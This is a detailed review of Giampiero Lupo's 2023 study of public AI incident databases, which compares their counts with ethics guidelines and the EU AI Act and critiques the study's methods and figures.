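# Giampiero Lupo's 2023 study of AI incidents and regulation

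## The study's question and its argument from earlier technologies

Giampiero Lupo's *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Law, Technology and Humans* in May 2023, examines what happens when AI systems fail and what lawmakers can learn from it. Lupo is a political scientist at the National Research Council of Italy who has worked mainly on the digital technology of courts. He also sits on the AI advisory body of the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ). The article discusses courts more often than its title suggests.

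Lupo's study began as a talk in September 2021, when Branco, Contini and Mohr ran eight online seminars on law and disaster, with the pandemic and recent fires and floods in mind. Branco, Contini and Mohr (2021), in the programme *Condition Critical*, put Lupo in a session with papers on Australian bushfires and on Peru's use of AI to choose who should get emergency aid. The talk's title used "accidents" where the article has "incidents", and in the abstract Lupo called the number of AI accidents so far low. When the seminars became a journal symposium, Branco, Contini and Mohr (2023), in *Condition Critical*, introduced the article as a study of technology causing disruption, after several articles on technology that had kept courts running during a disruption.

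Lupo asks whether lawmakers can learn what they need to know from records of AI failures, and he thinks they can, up to a point. He bases this partly on a count of failures in three public databases and partly on history. Accidents led to rules for cars, airliners, oil platforms and chemical plants, and they will plausibly do the same for AI.

The article defines an *AI incident* as a situation in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, real-world harm. Lupo chose a wide definition to lose as little data as possible. In the historical part, an incident is something unintended that ended in harm, damage or loss. The AI definition also covers near misses and, as worded, intended harm. The argument therefore moves from explosions that killed more than a hundred people to events that may be much milder.

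*Hard law* is binding law. *Soft law* covers guidelines, principles and codes that are not binding, or are less binding than a statute. They are quick to write but hard to enforce. A *black box* is a system whose workings outsiders cannot see, either because they are too complicated to follow or because the owner keeps them as a trade secret. With AI, these two causes can reinforce each other. Lupo notes that even an algorithm's developer may not understand it, which makes it a likelier candidate for secrecy than for a patent.

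The main piece of hard law in the article, the EU's AI Act, was still a draft when the article came out in 2023. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The draft sorts uses of AI by risk, and Lupo counts three levels. It bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk because they violate fundamental rights or EU values. High-risk systems, such as those for judging creditworthiness or asylum claims, are legal, but the providers who develop them and place them on the market have strict duties. Providers must manage the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to let people know when they are dealing with a machine. The Commission can add to the high-risk list within set areas, and Lupo approves because this lets the law change as knowledge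 of the risks grows.

### From accident to rule

Lupo's historical premise is that accidents lead to the regulation of new technologies. In this account, a new technology is so complex that nobody, including its makers, can find all its weak points in advance. An accident exposes one. Investigators work out what happened, and in doing so may reveal workings that a company had kept secret. Their findings become the basis for rules. Lupo draws this sequence from published histories, without new archival research, and some of the cases fit it better than others.

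The accumulated toll on American roads mattered more than any one crash. In 1966, about 50,000 people a year were dying. Until then, safety policy had tried to prevent collisions through better roads and brakes, education for drivers and pedestrians, and enforcement of traffic rules. In Lupo's account, a different approach spread from the late 1960s, which accepted that some crashes would happen and focused on reducing the injuries they caused. Carmakers had to build in seat belts and airbags, and responsibility shifted from the driver towards the manufacturer. This is the most useful case for an argument about databases because the evidence was a count of many separate events, which is also what an incident database holds.

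Of the earlier technologies, aviation has the clearest figures. In 2008 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's air travel agency, introduced language requirements for pilots and air traffic controllers. Those working on international flights had to reach level 4 on a six-level scale, and member states had until March 2011 to comply. Lupo traces the programme to the analysis of seven accidents between 1976 and 2001, in which 1,460 people died. Cookson (2009), in *Zagreb and Tenerife*, an article that Lupo cites, says that ICAO cited accidents of this kind to justify the programme, which is a weaker link than rules that resulted from an analysis. The requirements also came about three decades after the mid-air collision over Zagreb in 1976 and the runway collision at Tenerife in 1977.

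Lupo also credits the study of air accidents with helping to produce the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. The model represents a system's defences as a row of cheese slices, each with holes that keep moving and changing size. The front slice is what people do, such as a pilot starting to take off without clearance. Behind it are the conditions they work under, such as fatigue, then supervision, which fails when an airline pairs a captain and a first officer who should not fly together. The last slice is the organisation, which may, for example, have too few staff in a control centre. Usually, a hole in one slice has solid cheese behind it, but an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Cookson applies the model to both collisions. The model is useful to lawmakers because it draws attention away from whoever made the last mistake. Lupo also worries more generally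 that the search for a culprit, whether driver or carmaker, biases the information and hides what might prevent the next accident.

In 1988, a pump leak on the British oil platform Piper Alpha led to an explosion and a fire, and other installations kept feeding into the platform while it burned. The disaster killed 167 people and cost insurers about £1.7 billion. Lupo attributes it mainly to poor communication between shifts. The government then moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, so that no single body had to weigh safety against production. It also began requiring every offshore installation to have a safety case based on an analysis of its risks. Lupo mentions in passing that Norway's system inspired the new one. If so, people already knew how to regulate a platform before Piper Alpha, and the disaster made the government willing to do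 it.

Lupo's examples also include the Seveso disaster of July 1976, when an accident at a chemical plant in northern Italy exposed nearby residents to the highest dioxin levels known for a residential population. Lupo writes that the disaster gave a decisive push to the EU's "Seveso directive" on plants with large stocks of dangerous substances, but cites the 1996 directive, which was the second. The first dates from 1982, as Magenta (2026) recounts in *Seveso, 50 years on*. The current version covers more than 11,000 installations, according to the European Commission's *Seveso report European industrial safety improved* (2025).

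The slip does not weaken Lupo's argument that accidents lead to investigations and then to rules. Legislative documents from 1979 and 1996 support it better than the article's own paragraph does. In its *Proposal for a Council Directive on the major accident hazards* (1979), the European Commission states that the debates after Seveso led it to prepare the text. It also lists other accidents, including the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people according to the Commission's *Seveso II general presentation and explanation of requirements*. The Commission also proposed a duty to notify the authorities of major accidents and a data bank to hold the results. In the recitals of *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), the Council of the European Union reports that analysis of the accidents reported in the Community had traced most of them to failings of management or organisation,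 and gives this as its reason for laying down principles for management systems. The directive's controls on land use respond to the accidents at Bhopal and Mexico City, where homes stood close to dangerous sites.

In the 1979 proposal, the Commission also argued that national rules differed so much that they distorted competition in the common market, which is a reason for a directive whether or not accidents happen.

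Lupo also uses aviation to predict how AI regulation will develop. Lupo argues that complex technologies need expert intermediaries, so bodies like the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will plausibly appear for AI, and that common standards will follow because the technology crosses borders. Lupo also expects regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the agency meant to control it, often because only the industry has the technical knowledge. The FAA, for example, relies on industry experts for pilot tests, medical examinations and assessments of airworthiness. Lupo finds this worrying but workable because crashes are expensive for airlines, so both the industry and the regulator want safe aircraft. In shipping, by contrast, insurance protects the companies. Lupo argues that AI incidents can also hurt profits, so capture will plausibly spread to AI.

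That last step is hard to follow. Shared interests would make capture less harmful, but the gap in knowledge between industry and regulator is what makes it likely. Lupo also doesn't address whether an AI system's failure hurts its maker nearly as much as a crash hurts an airline.

### How much the history can carry

Lupo relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow for the claim that some accidents are inevitable, but gets one of Perrow's two conditions backwards. Lupo writes that high technologies combine complexity with the "loose coupling" of their components, which makes some incidents unavoidable. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, applies it to systems that are complex and *tightly* coupled. He sees loose coupling as part of the remedy. A tightly coupled system has little slack, and its steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, so one failure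 sets off the next before anyone understands what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can step in for an absent one. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, four failures that were each easy to handle alone combined to melt more than half the reactor core.

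This is probably a slip, since Lupo draws the same conclusion that Perrow draws about tight coupling. But even with the word corrected, the argument depends on whether AI systems are tightly coupled, which Lupo doesn't ask. Software that trades shares on its own may well be tightly coupled, but a program that drafts a letter for a clerk to review is not.

Perrow also separates these inevitable "system accidents", which are rare, from failures of single components, which are far more common and preventable. Perrow considers Bhopal and Chernobyl avoidable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think Perrow is too pessimistic even about complex, tightly coupled systems. They argue that engineers can rule out whole classes of accident by analysing hazards beforehand, without foreseeing every possible accident, just as shipbuilders can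 fit lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship might sink. This bears directly on the first link of Lupo's chain. If analysis can find many weak points in advance, lawmakers need not wait for accidents to expose them, and incident records become one source of knowledge among others.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Rules followed in every case, so the set cannot show how often an accident changes nothing. Perrow makes a similar complaint about accident investigators, who find conditions A and B at a plant that failed and blame them without checking for plants that had A and B and did not fail. Perrow's entry also includes some material for a fairer test. Three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential but lacked the other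 conditions that made Bhopal a catastrophe. The history should cover regulators' responses to events like these, if any, as well as Piper Alpha.

Lupo does not claim that rules follow automatically from accidents. He writes that an accident's influence depends on the deaths and damage it causes, how far information about it spreads, what part experts play in spreading that information, and how heavily the media cover the event. These factors are sensible, but he lists them in a single sentence and never checks the cases against them. Most of them also have more to do with attention than with knowledge. That difference matters a great deal for the article's question, because a database of small failures may inform lawmakers well without alarming anybody.

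Public alarm led to the first Seveso directive, and accident reports from the following years helped improve the second. This pattern suggests that incident records may be more useful for correcting a law than for bringing one about. Lupo acknowledges that AI regulation has so far developed somewhat differently, with fear and uncertainty setting off a rush to regulate while evidence from incidents was still scarce. The Commission drew up its list of high-risk AI systems in 2021, before it had its own way of collecting incident reports.

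## The three databases and how the study sorts AI failures

There were no official records of AI failures, so Lupo relied on news stories that private organisations had collected. Lupo used three databases that were open to the public and recorded details of each case, such as the sector or type of technology. There were few other databases to choose from.

The *Where in the World is AI?* map, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Institute, had 430 cases from 2006 to 2021. It covered helpful uses of AI as well as harmful ones, so only some of its cases are incidents. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, had 2,052 reports from 2017 to 2022. Each report is a single article, and several articles often cover the same incident. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository had 871 cases from 2019 to 2022.

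### From news story to entry

Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago interviewed people behind the databases for *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (2023) and described how a news story becomes an entry. At the AIAAIC repository, someone spots a story through a news alert, a newsletter or the public submission form. Editors then assess, classify and summarise it, and the managing editor approves the entry before it goes online. The story must have appeared in trusted mainstream media, such as Reuters or the *Financial Times*, and not only in the technical press. For the map, staff checked by hand that each case came from a credible source, and the managing editor had to approve it. The AIID's editors work from a written guide and file all the articles about one event under a single incident. None of the databases had a detailed procedure for disputing an entry.

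Lupo describes the data as voluntary contributions from the public. But Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most contributors to the AIID had submitted one report while a handful had submitted hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors.

The databases also differ in what they accept. The AIID requires an alleged harm or near harm. By late 2023 the AIAAIC repository also had a category for "issues", meaning public concerns about a system without evidence of an incident or a recognised harm. Lupo treats all 871 AIAAIC cases as incidents, but some may fall outside even his wide definition.

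### What Lupo counts

Lupo counts incidents by the categories the databases already use instead of creating a new taxonomy. The types of technology come from the AIID, and the sectors and issues come from the AIAAIC repository. The two databases hold different sets of cases, so Lupo cannot combine their counts to find, for example, how many police incidents involved facial recognition.

On the map, which has since gone offline, 323 of the 430 entries (75%) were about harmful AI and 22% were about beneficial AI. Lupo thinks this may confirm that the media prefer bad news, and worries that the coverage could make experts and lawmakers distrust AI. The split may also reflect the choices of the map's editors, who selected the stories and never defined "harmful" or "helpful". Either way, Lupo's recommendation to collect examples of AI that works well is sensible.

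Image processing is the most common named technology in the AIID, at 9.40% of entries. Autonomous vehicles and natural language processing (software that handles human language) follow at 8.72% each. Decision-making systems and facial recognition each account for 8.05%, and 20.81% of entries fall under "other".

Lupo does not give the number of entries behind these percentages. By this report's own calculation, all 21 percentages in the table fit a total of 149 entries, but not a total of 2,052. A total of 149 would mean 14 entries for image processing, 13 each for autonomous vehicles and language processing, and 31 for "other". Image processing would then lead autonomous vehicles and language processing by only one entry, so the percentages are less solid than they look.

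The total is probably so small because the AI Incident Database (AIID) had classified only some of its incidents by technology. The AIID announced its first taxonomy in July 2021. An early version, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), appears to cover about 100 incidents, based on the yes-or-no fields in the database's *CSETv0* (for example, 8 incidents involved deaths and 92 did not). Annotators described the technology with open-ended tags, so Lupo's 149 entries may be tags rather than incidents. The tag for recommendation engines has nine entries both there and in Lupo's table, though other categories match less closely. Classification remained incomplete afterwards. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2025 paper by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who run or work with the database, reports that 214 of more than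 750 incidents had a CSET classification.

The early classification also recorded how severe each incident was, which Lupo's counts leave out. Annotators rated the harm as negligible in 46 cases, meaning a minor inconvenience or an easily remedied expense, and as severe in only 6. Lupo's counts give a fatal crash and a minor inconvenience equal weight, so lawmakers cannot use them to determine which technology is the most dangerous.

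Lupo uses the AIAAIC repository to sort incidents by sector. Technology has the largest share, at 29.8%, and government is second. Lupo's text gives government's share as 21.54%, but the chart shows 22.5%. The chart is right, since the appendix lists 196 government incidents, which is 22.5% of 871. Police account for 78 of the 196, immigration for 18 and the justice system for 11. In one government incident, Canadian immigration officials used facial recognition on travellers at Toronto's Pearson airport in 2016 without their consent.

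Whether government ranks second depends on the database. In the AI Incident Database's listing of the early CSET classification, which covers roughly 100 incidents, public administration and defence came fourth with 12 incidents, behind information and communication, transport, and entertainment.

The AIAAIC repository also gives each incident one or more *issue labels* describing what went wrong. In Lupo's chart of 34 labels, reliability has 18.6%, privacy 17.7%, discrimination 12.2%, safety 9.5% and surveillance 7.7%. Lupo presents these percentages as the distribution of incidents, but elsewhere in the article reports 129 surveillance incidents out of 871, or 14.8%, almost twice the figure in the chart.

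Both figures can be right if the chart shows shares of labels. If 129 labels make up 7.7% of the total, there were about 1,675 labels, or nearly two per incident. Reliability problems would then have affected about 36% of the incidents, and reading the chart's percentages as shares of incidents would make each problem seem about half as common as it was. The table below gives estimates on this basis, which again are not Lupo's, next to the counts that Rodrigues and colleagues made in 2022.

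| Issue label | Share of labels | Estimated incidents | Estimated share of 871 incidents | Separate count, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 18.6% | about 310 | 36% | 307 |
| Privacy | 17.7% | about 300 | 34% | 361 |
| Discrimination | 12.2% | about 205 | 23% | 206 |
| Safety | 9.5% | about 160 | 18% | 178 |
| Surveillance | 7.7% | 129 (Lupo's figure) | 15% | not given |

The close match for reliability and discrimination suggests that the method is sound. But privacy is well ahead of reliability in the separate count, so Lupo's ranking of the top two issues is uncertain. The repository may have changed between the two counts, or the teams may have searched it differently.

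### The same issues in different sectors

Lupo also finds that the same issues recur across sectors. Reliability and privacy problems appeared in 65% of the 25 sectors, and discrimination in 56%. (The first figure must be slightly off, because 16 of 25 is 64% and 17 is 68%.) Lupo concludes that failures in one sector can help lawmakers regulate another where AI is still rare, such as the courts. This would be useful if it worked, because the 11 incidents in the justice system are too few to learn much from.

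The same issues probably do recur across sectors. Eight of the 25 sectors had only one or two incidents each, so any issue was unlikely to appear in all of them. But two incidents can share a label and have little else in common. A car that misses a stop sign and a program that misquotes a statute are both unreliable, but no single rule would fix both. According to *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study from the University of Waterloo in Canada, Burema and colleagues had earlier compared incidents in policing, education, politics, health care and the car industry, and found that some ethical concerns were universal while others depended heavily on how a sector was organised.

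Lupo's count of discrimination incidents in the automotive sector also looks doubtful. Lupo reports 32, compared with 64 in government and 15 in health care. Lupo's chart shows about 57 automotive incidents altogether, so more than half would have involved discrimination, yet Lupo gives no example of one. Either the figure is wrong or the editors used the label very loosely.

### What the counts cannot show

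Lupo rates the quality and reliability of the public databases as "moderate". He objects that people decide arbitrarily what to include and how to check and classify it, and that nobody outside holds them to account. He gives this rating after presenting the results and does not revisit them to consider which ones are affected.

The counts depend on press coverage. As Richards and colleagues point out, journalists tend to report incidents that are surprising or controversial, and may pay more attention to some victims than to others. Only a small fraction of published stories reach the AIID, and almost all of those are in English. Harms that nobody has yet investigated or described are likely to be missing.

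The editors' own interests also affect what gets recorded. Atherton (2026), an editor at the AIID, writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that he noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, then searched the local press and worked backwards in time. More than a dozen incidents from Kosovo entered the database in one three-month batch. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same caution applies to Lupo's 78 police incidents, which may partly reflect how closely journalists and campaigners watch the police.

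The databases also don't record how many AI systems are in use, so nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate. If police forces used AI a hundred times as often as courts did, for example, police AI would be the safer of the two, even with 78 incidents against 11 in the justice system. Lupo recognizes this problem for the courts, attributing their low count to the scarcity of AI there, but still describes the high count for government as a high risk.

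One partial substitute is to compare incidents with the total volume of AI news. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, does this in its AI Incidents Monitor, which has compiled about 18,700 incidents and hazards from news articles. Incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but they have fallen as a share of all AI news. This comparison accounts for the growth in coverage of AI, but not for the growth in its use.

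The issue labels also overlap. Lupo's chart has separate labels for "fairness" and "bias/discrimination", and for "copyright" and "intellectual property abuse/misuse". "Reliability" is hard to tell from "robustness" or "effectiveness". Editors can also leave a label off. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* checked 20 random AIAAIC entries from 2023 and 2024 that had no privacy or ethics label, and found that 12 met its definitions of a privacy or ethics incident. The sample was tiny and the definitions were broad, but the result suggests that the labels miss many cases.

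Incidents in the AIID can involve very different amounts of harm. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AIID counts the scandal as one incident, the same as a single car crash, although it harmed many families over a period with no clear beginning or end. A chatbot can repeat the same error to thousands of users, and editors must decide how many entries to create. Some harms, such as a video site's recommendations spreading false claims about an election, may be visible only across a whole society. Paeth and colleagues also report that annotators disagree even after repeated work on definitions and examples, partly because they have different cultural and personal experiences.

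### Later ways of using the databases

Lupo hopes that incident records will help make opaque AI systems easier to understand. Richards and colleagues think the AIID has largely failed to do this. They cite Lupo among critics who say that news reports have too little technical detail to help developers avoid repeating mistakes, although Lupo's stated complaints are about arbitrariness and accountability.

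Their study covers 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, downloaded in March 2025. At the beginning of 2023, the AIID had started tagging public responses from the organisations responsible, hoping to learn more about the causes of incidents. By the time of the study, it had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents. Only 5 of the 163 were the official responses it was looking for. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had begun posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Even these five had too little technical detail to help other developers. Most of the other reports contained quotes that journalists or regulators had obtained, or the reactions of victims and politicians.

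Richards and colleagues argue that the database is most useful for recording these reactions, because they show how society responds to a failure. In 2023, parents and pupils at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude images of female students had been circulating. The police had no images, but students and parents campaigned, the state committed to drafting new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on such images. This fits Lupo's sequence from accident to rule quite well, except that lawmakers were reacting to one notorious case and had no count of incidents and hardly any technical findings.

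The Waterloo study builds the taxonomy that Lupo's article lacks. Two researchers read 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository and sorted them into 13 types across four stages: training, deployment, application, and communication with users. They found that 61% involved the application stage, which includes making fake images of real people. They also coded the causes of each incident, allowing more than one. Decisions and practices within organisations contributed to 58% of the incidents, individuals' actions to 34%, and technical faults in the AI to only 12%. Knowing the causes is more useful to a lawmaker than a count of privacy labels, because a missing consent procedure calls for a different rule from a faulty algorithm. Like Lupo's sample, this one is biased towards incidents the press covered, and the researchers acknowledge that it contains few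 failures known only inside companies.

Reading incidents by hand is slow, and the databases keep growing. By its own count, the AIID had more than 5,000 reports by January 2026, and its incident numbers reached 1618 with the batch for May to July. The AIAAIC repository had almost 1,200 entries in November 2023. Booth (2026), a reporter at *Time*, writes that reported incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The yearly totals keep changing as editors add older cases, so they are a poor guide to how fast harm is growing.

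Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to classify incidents. The model summarises the reports on each incident and assigns categories from two taxonomies of AI risk developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It then rates the severity of each type of harm in a separate step, without seeing the commentary in the original reports, because that commentary had led to errors. It also assigns a risk level under the AI Act. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT, which publishes the results, now reports that the classifier agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The method classifies every incident, which solves the problem of the 149 entries, but it cannot correct for what the press leaves out.

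The results also suggest that Lupo's ranking of technologies is out of date. In the article's table, chatbots had 3 of the 149 entries and content manipulation had 8. MIT reports that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to AI that was not capable or robust enough fell. MIT also found that about half of all reported incidents were intentional, whereas annotators of the early AIID incidents classified 72 as accidents and only 4 as deliberate or expected. This comparison is rough because the two classifications define intent differently. But when a scammer clones a voice, the system is working as designed, so an aviation-style investigation may find no fault to repair.

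## How the study compares incidents with ethics guidelines and the draft AI Act

Lupo takes the sectors, technologies and issues that are common in the incident databases and looks at how much attention each gets in ethics guidelines and in the 2021 draft of the AI Act. He treats a mismatch as a possible gap. His figures for the guidelines are percentages from his own earlier study, while for the draft Act he only notes whether the text covers a subject.

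### The 108 ethics documents

The earlier study, Lupo's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers 108 sets of principles for AI. Public bodies wrote 36% of them, non-profits 33% and private organisations 31%. They range from Google's objectives for AI to a Hippocratic oath for data scientists, and 102 of the 108 are not binding. A research assistant read the documents sentence by sentence and assigned a code to each principle or risk, and a senior researcher checked the work. This produced 70 codes. The percentage given for each code is the share of documents that mention it at all, so a passing sentence counts as much as a chapter.

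Transparency appears in 83% of the documents and non-discrimination in 80%. These figures describe only this collection, because the researchers chose documents for variety and could read only English, French, Spanish and German. The appendix also lists one 2017 document from the Center for Democracy & Technology twice. A bigger problem is that the dated documents stop in 2019, while the incidents in the AIAAIC repository run from 2019 to 2022, so most of the guidelines could not have responded to the incidents Lupo compares them with.

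In the 2023 study, Lupo writes that 32.4% of the documents provide for the analysis of best practices, but the table in the 2022 article gives 16.7%. This looks like a copying error, because the 2022 article gives 32.41% as the share of documents that an organisation drafted using only its own staff.

The other, more important discrepancy is that Lupo reports 68% of the documents mention reliability, but the 2022 study has no code for it. The 67.6% figure in that study belongs to two other codes, "risks" and "safety mechanisms". The table below compares the five most common issue labels in the AIAAIC repository with the closest codes. All the incident shares except the one for surveillance are estimates.

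| Issue | Share of AIAAIC incidents | Share of documents, 2023 article | Closest code in the 2022 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | about 36% | 68% | Robustness, 19.4% |
| Privacy | about 34% | not given | Privacy protection, 63% |
| Discrimination | about 23% | 80% | No discrimination, 79.6% |
| Safety | about 18% | not given | Safety mechanisms, 67.6% |
| Surveillance | 15% | 13% | Avoiding surveillance, 13.0% |

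Lupo concludes that the guidelines widely cover the main problems in the incidents. This is true of discrimination and privacy. For reliability, the most common incident label, this depends on which guideline code is matched to it. Safety mechanisms include repeated testing before release, which would catch some unreliable systems, so 19.4% probably understates how widely the guidelines cover reliability. But if robustness is the better match, Lupo overlooked one of the largest gaps in his data.

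Only 37% of the documents mention possible benefits of AI, which Lupo takes as a sign that the people who write guidelines are wary of it. The coding method may partly explain the low figure, because the researchers coded only the pages that set out principles and guidelines, and people tend to praise a technology in the introduction.

### Ethics washing

A company that publishes ethical principles can use them to argue that it needs no law, and nobody can enforce the principles against it. Critics call this *ethics washing*. Lupo accepts that it happens, and the 2022 study gives some grounds for suspicion, since private organisations wrote 68% of the documents drafted purely in-house. But he argues that guidelines offer some direction while there is no law, that the people who write them often know the field at first hand, and that their principles can prepare the way for binding rules.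 The documents themselves call for binding rules in 58% of cases.

The AI Act is a good example of ethics guidelines influencing law. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal, the requirements for high-risk systems derive from a 52-member expert group's 2019 guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Those guidelines are among Lupo's 108 documents. The Commission had set up the group itself, so the example is weak evidence about codes that companies write independently. On data protection, existing law influenced the guidelines. Lupo found in 2022 that the guidelines he studied mostly repeated principles from existing law, and 15% of them cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation by name.

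The 2022 study also reports that private organisations' documents with more passages on safety mechanisms tend to have more on accountability, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Lupo infers that companies support outside scrutiny. But longer documents are likely to have more passages on both topics, and Lupo does not mention adjusting for length.

### Government and the courts

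Government accounts for more than a fifth of AIAAIC incidents, but Lupo reports that only two of the 108 documents (1.85%) address AI in public administration. The true number must be higher, because the appendix to the 2022 study lists *Responsible AI in the Government of Canada*, the UK government's guide to using AI in the public sector, and nine German theses on algorithms in administration. Also, 58% of the documents are about AI in general, and a general principle against discrimination applies to a ministry as much as to a bank. Still, Lupo was right to point out that few documents specifically address a sector with so many reported failures.

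Lupo condenses the draft Act's list of high-risk uses into 18 entries, ten of which concern the police, migration authorities or courts. The police also have the most incidents in the databases of any part of government. This is probably the closest match between the databases and the draft, though Lupo does not remark on it. The match doesn't show that incidents shaped the list, because the same press coverage may have supplied the databases' incidents and raised the Commission's concerns.

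Lupo finds it notable that the draft strictly regulates AI in the courts even though the repository has only 11 incidents from the justice system. He calls the concern "partially corroborated" by the incidents. But the European Commission's memorandum describes the list as covering systems that have already caused harm or probably soon will, so a system could be included without many past incidents. A wrong judgment can deprive someone of their liberty, which is a reason to regulate before there are many cases. Lupo also makes the treatment of courts sound broader than it was. Only one of the 18 entries, on examining law and case law, covers the work of judges, and the proposal left out purely administrative tasks such as removing names from published judgments.

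The list of high-risk uses in the 2024 Act no longer includes deepfake detection by police, crime analytics or checks on the authenticity of travel documents. New entries include systems that monitor exams for cheating, set prices for life and health insurance, or aim to influence elections. A system in a listed area is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. Crime analytics was one of three examples Lupo gave of government AI that the draft covered, so the law now covers slightly less government AI than he expected.

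The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 law that amends the Act and postpones its high-risk rules, narrows the category again for AI inside products. An AI component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, so features that only add convenience or improve performance do not count.

### Autonomous vehicles

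Autonomous vehicles are among the technologies that appear most often in the AI Incident Database, and Lupo finds it interesting that the draft AI Act's high-risk list omits them. It omits them because other laws cover them. The list he summarises, Annex III, contains only stand-alone systems. A different part of the proposal covers AI in products, and the Commission states in the memorandum that the proposal "would not directly apply" to cars and aircraft.

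The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a copy of the proposal sent out for comments in 2021, would apply only Article 84, which is about reviewing the Act, to products under a list of existing laws, mostly on transport. The Commission would have to take the high-risk requirements into account when it made new rules under those laws.

The final Act keeps this arrangement. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union confirms that such products are mostly not directly subject to the Act, and that the laws for each sector will incorporate its requirements "in due course". Lupo may therefore have come close to identifying a real gap, but the gap would be in vehicle law, which he does not examine. Until vehicle law incorporates the requirements, a driverless car does not have to meet the Act's standards for data quality or human oversight, unless vehicle law already has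 its own equivalent.

Lupo also compares categories that don't match, since the AI Incident Database sorts incidents by technology, whereas the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. Image processing, which ranks first in the database's table, is also missing from the high-risk list. It shouldn't be on the list, because similar software can sort holiday photographs or pick a suspect out of a crowd.

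### Surveillance

Lupo writes that the proposal does not mention issues with using AI for surveillance, and suggests that public institutions are ambivalent because they find the technology useful. The first claim is wrong, because the proposal bans the police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with limited exceptions. An example is scanning the faces of a passing crowd and matching them against a database. One reason the Commission gives for the ban, in recital 18, is that the practice may "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance". Biometric identification is also the first entry in Lupo's own table of high-risk systems.

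The suggestion of ambivalence is better supported. The proposal's exceptions allowed police to use live facial recognition to search for missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects in serious crimes. The ban did not cover private companies, or police who run facial recognition on recorded footage. The proposal classified those uses as high-risk but allowed them.

The final Act goes further than the 2021 draft, and surveillance is now one of the main subjects of its bans, which have applied since February 2025. It keeps the ban on live identification by police, again with exceptions. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use biometric data to work out a person's race, religion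 or political opinions. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to this part of the Act.

### COMPAS and the question of influence

Lupo makes only one specific suggestion about how an incident may have shaped the draft. It concerns COMPAS, a program several US jurisdictions use to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Critics said it linked high risk with belonging to an ethnic minority. The case received a great deal of attention from journalists and academics, and Lupo suggests this may be one reason the Commission put criminal risk assessment on the high-risk list.

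In the 2022 study, Lupo slightly misstates the evidence against COMPAS, writing that the news organisation ProPublica found the program had learned from judges' biased decisions. ProPublica compared the program's scores with later reoffending. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been rated high-risk. This is strong evidence of unequal errors, but it does not show what caused them.

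The suggestion about the Commission is plausible, but Lupo acknowledges that the paper cannot assess how far incidents in government influenced the Commission's strategy. Yet a few pages later he writes that the analysis "confirms the link" between regulation and information about incidents. It doesn't confirm the link, because his evidence is only a well-known case and a later rule on the same subject. To show influence, he would have needed the Commission's impact assessment, the replies to its public consultation or interviews with the officials who drafted the list.

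The final AI Act is stricter than the draft on systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime. It bans those that rely solely on profiling or personality traits. A program like COMPAS, which also uses a person's criminal record, would probably remain legal but high-risk.

### What a mismatch can show

Lupo contrasts the "high number" of surveillance incidents with the little attention that guidelines pay to the subject. Surveillance appears in 14.8% of incidents and 13% of documents, but these shares can't be compared directly. An incident has about two labels on average, while a guideline can touch on dozens of subjects in a few pages. Nobody knows what share of documents would be the right response to 14.8% of incidents, so the gap between the two percentages, whether small or large, doesn't show whether guidelines neglect surveillance.

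Comparing ranks is a little fairer to Lupo. Surveillance ranks fifth among the 34 issue labels in the repository but only joint 39th among the 70 codes in the documents, which suggests that the guidelines gave it a low priority. But this result depends on how the researchers defined their categories. The 2022 table defines the surveillance code as avoiding the use of AI for surveillance, so a document that only asked for strict safeguards on facial images might count under privacy, which 63% of the documents mention.

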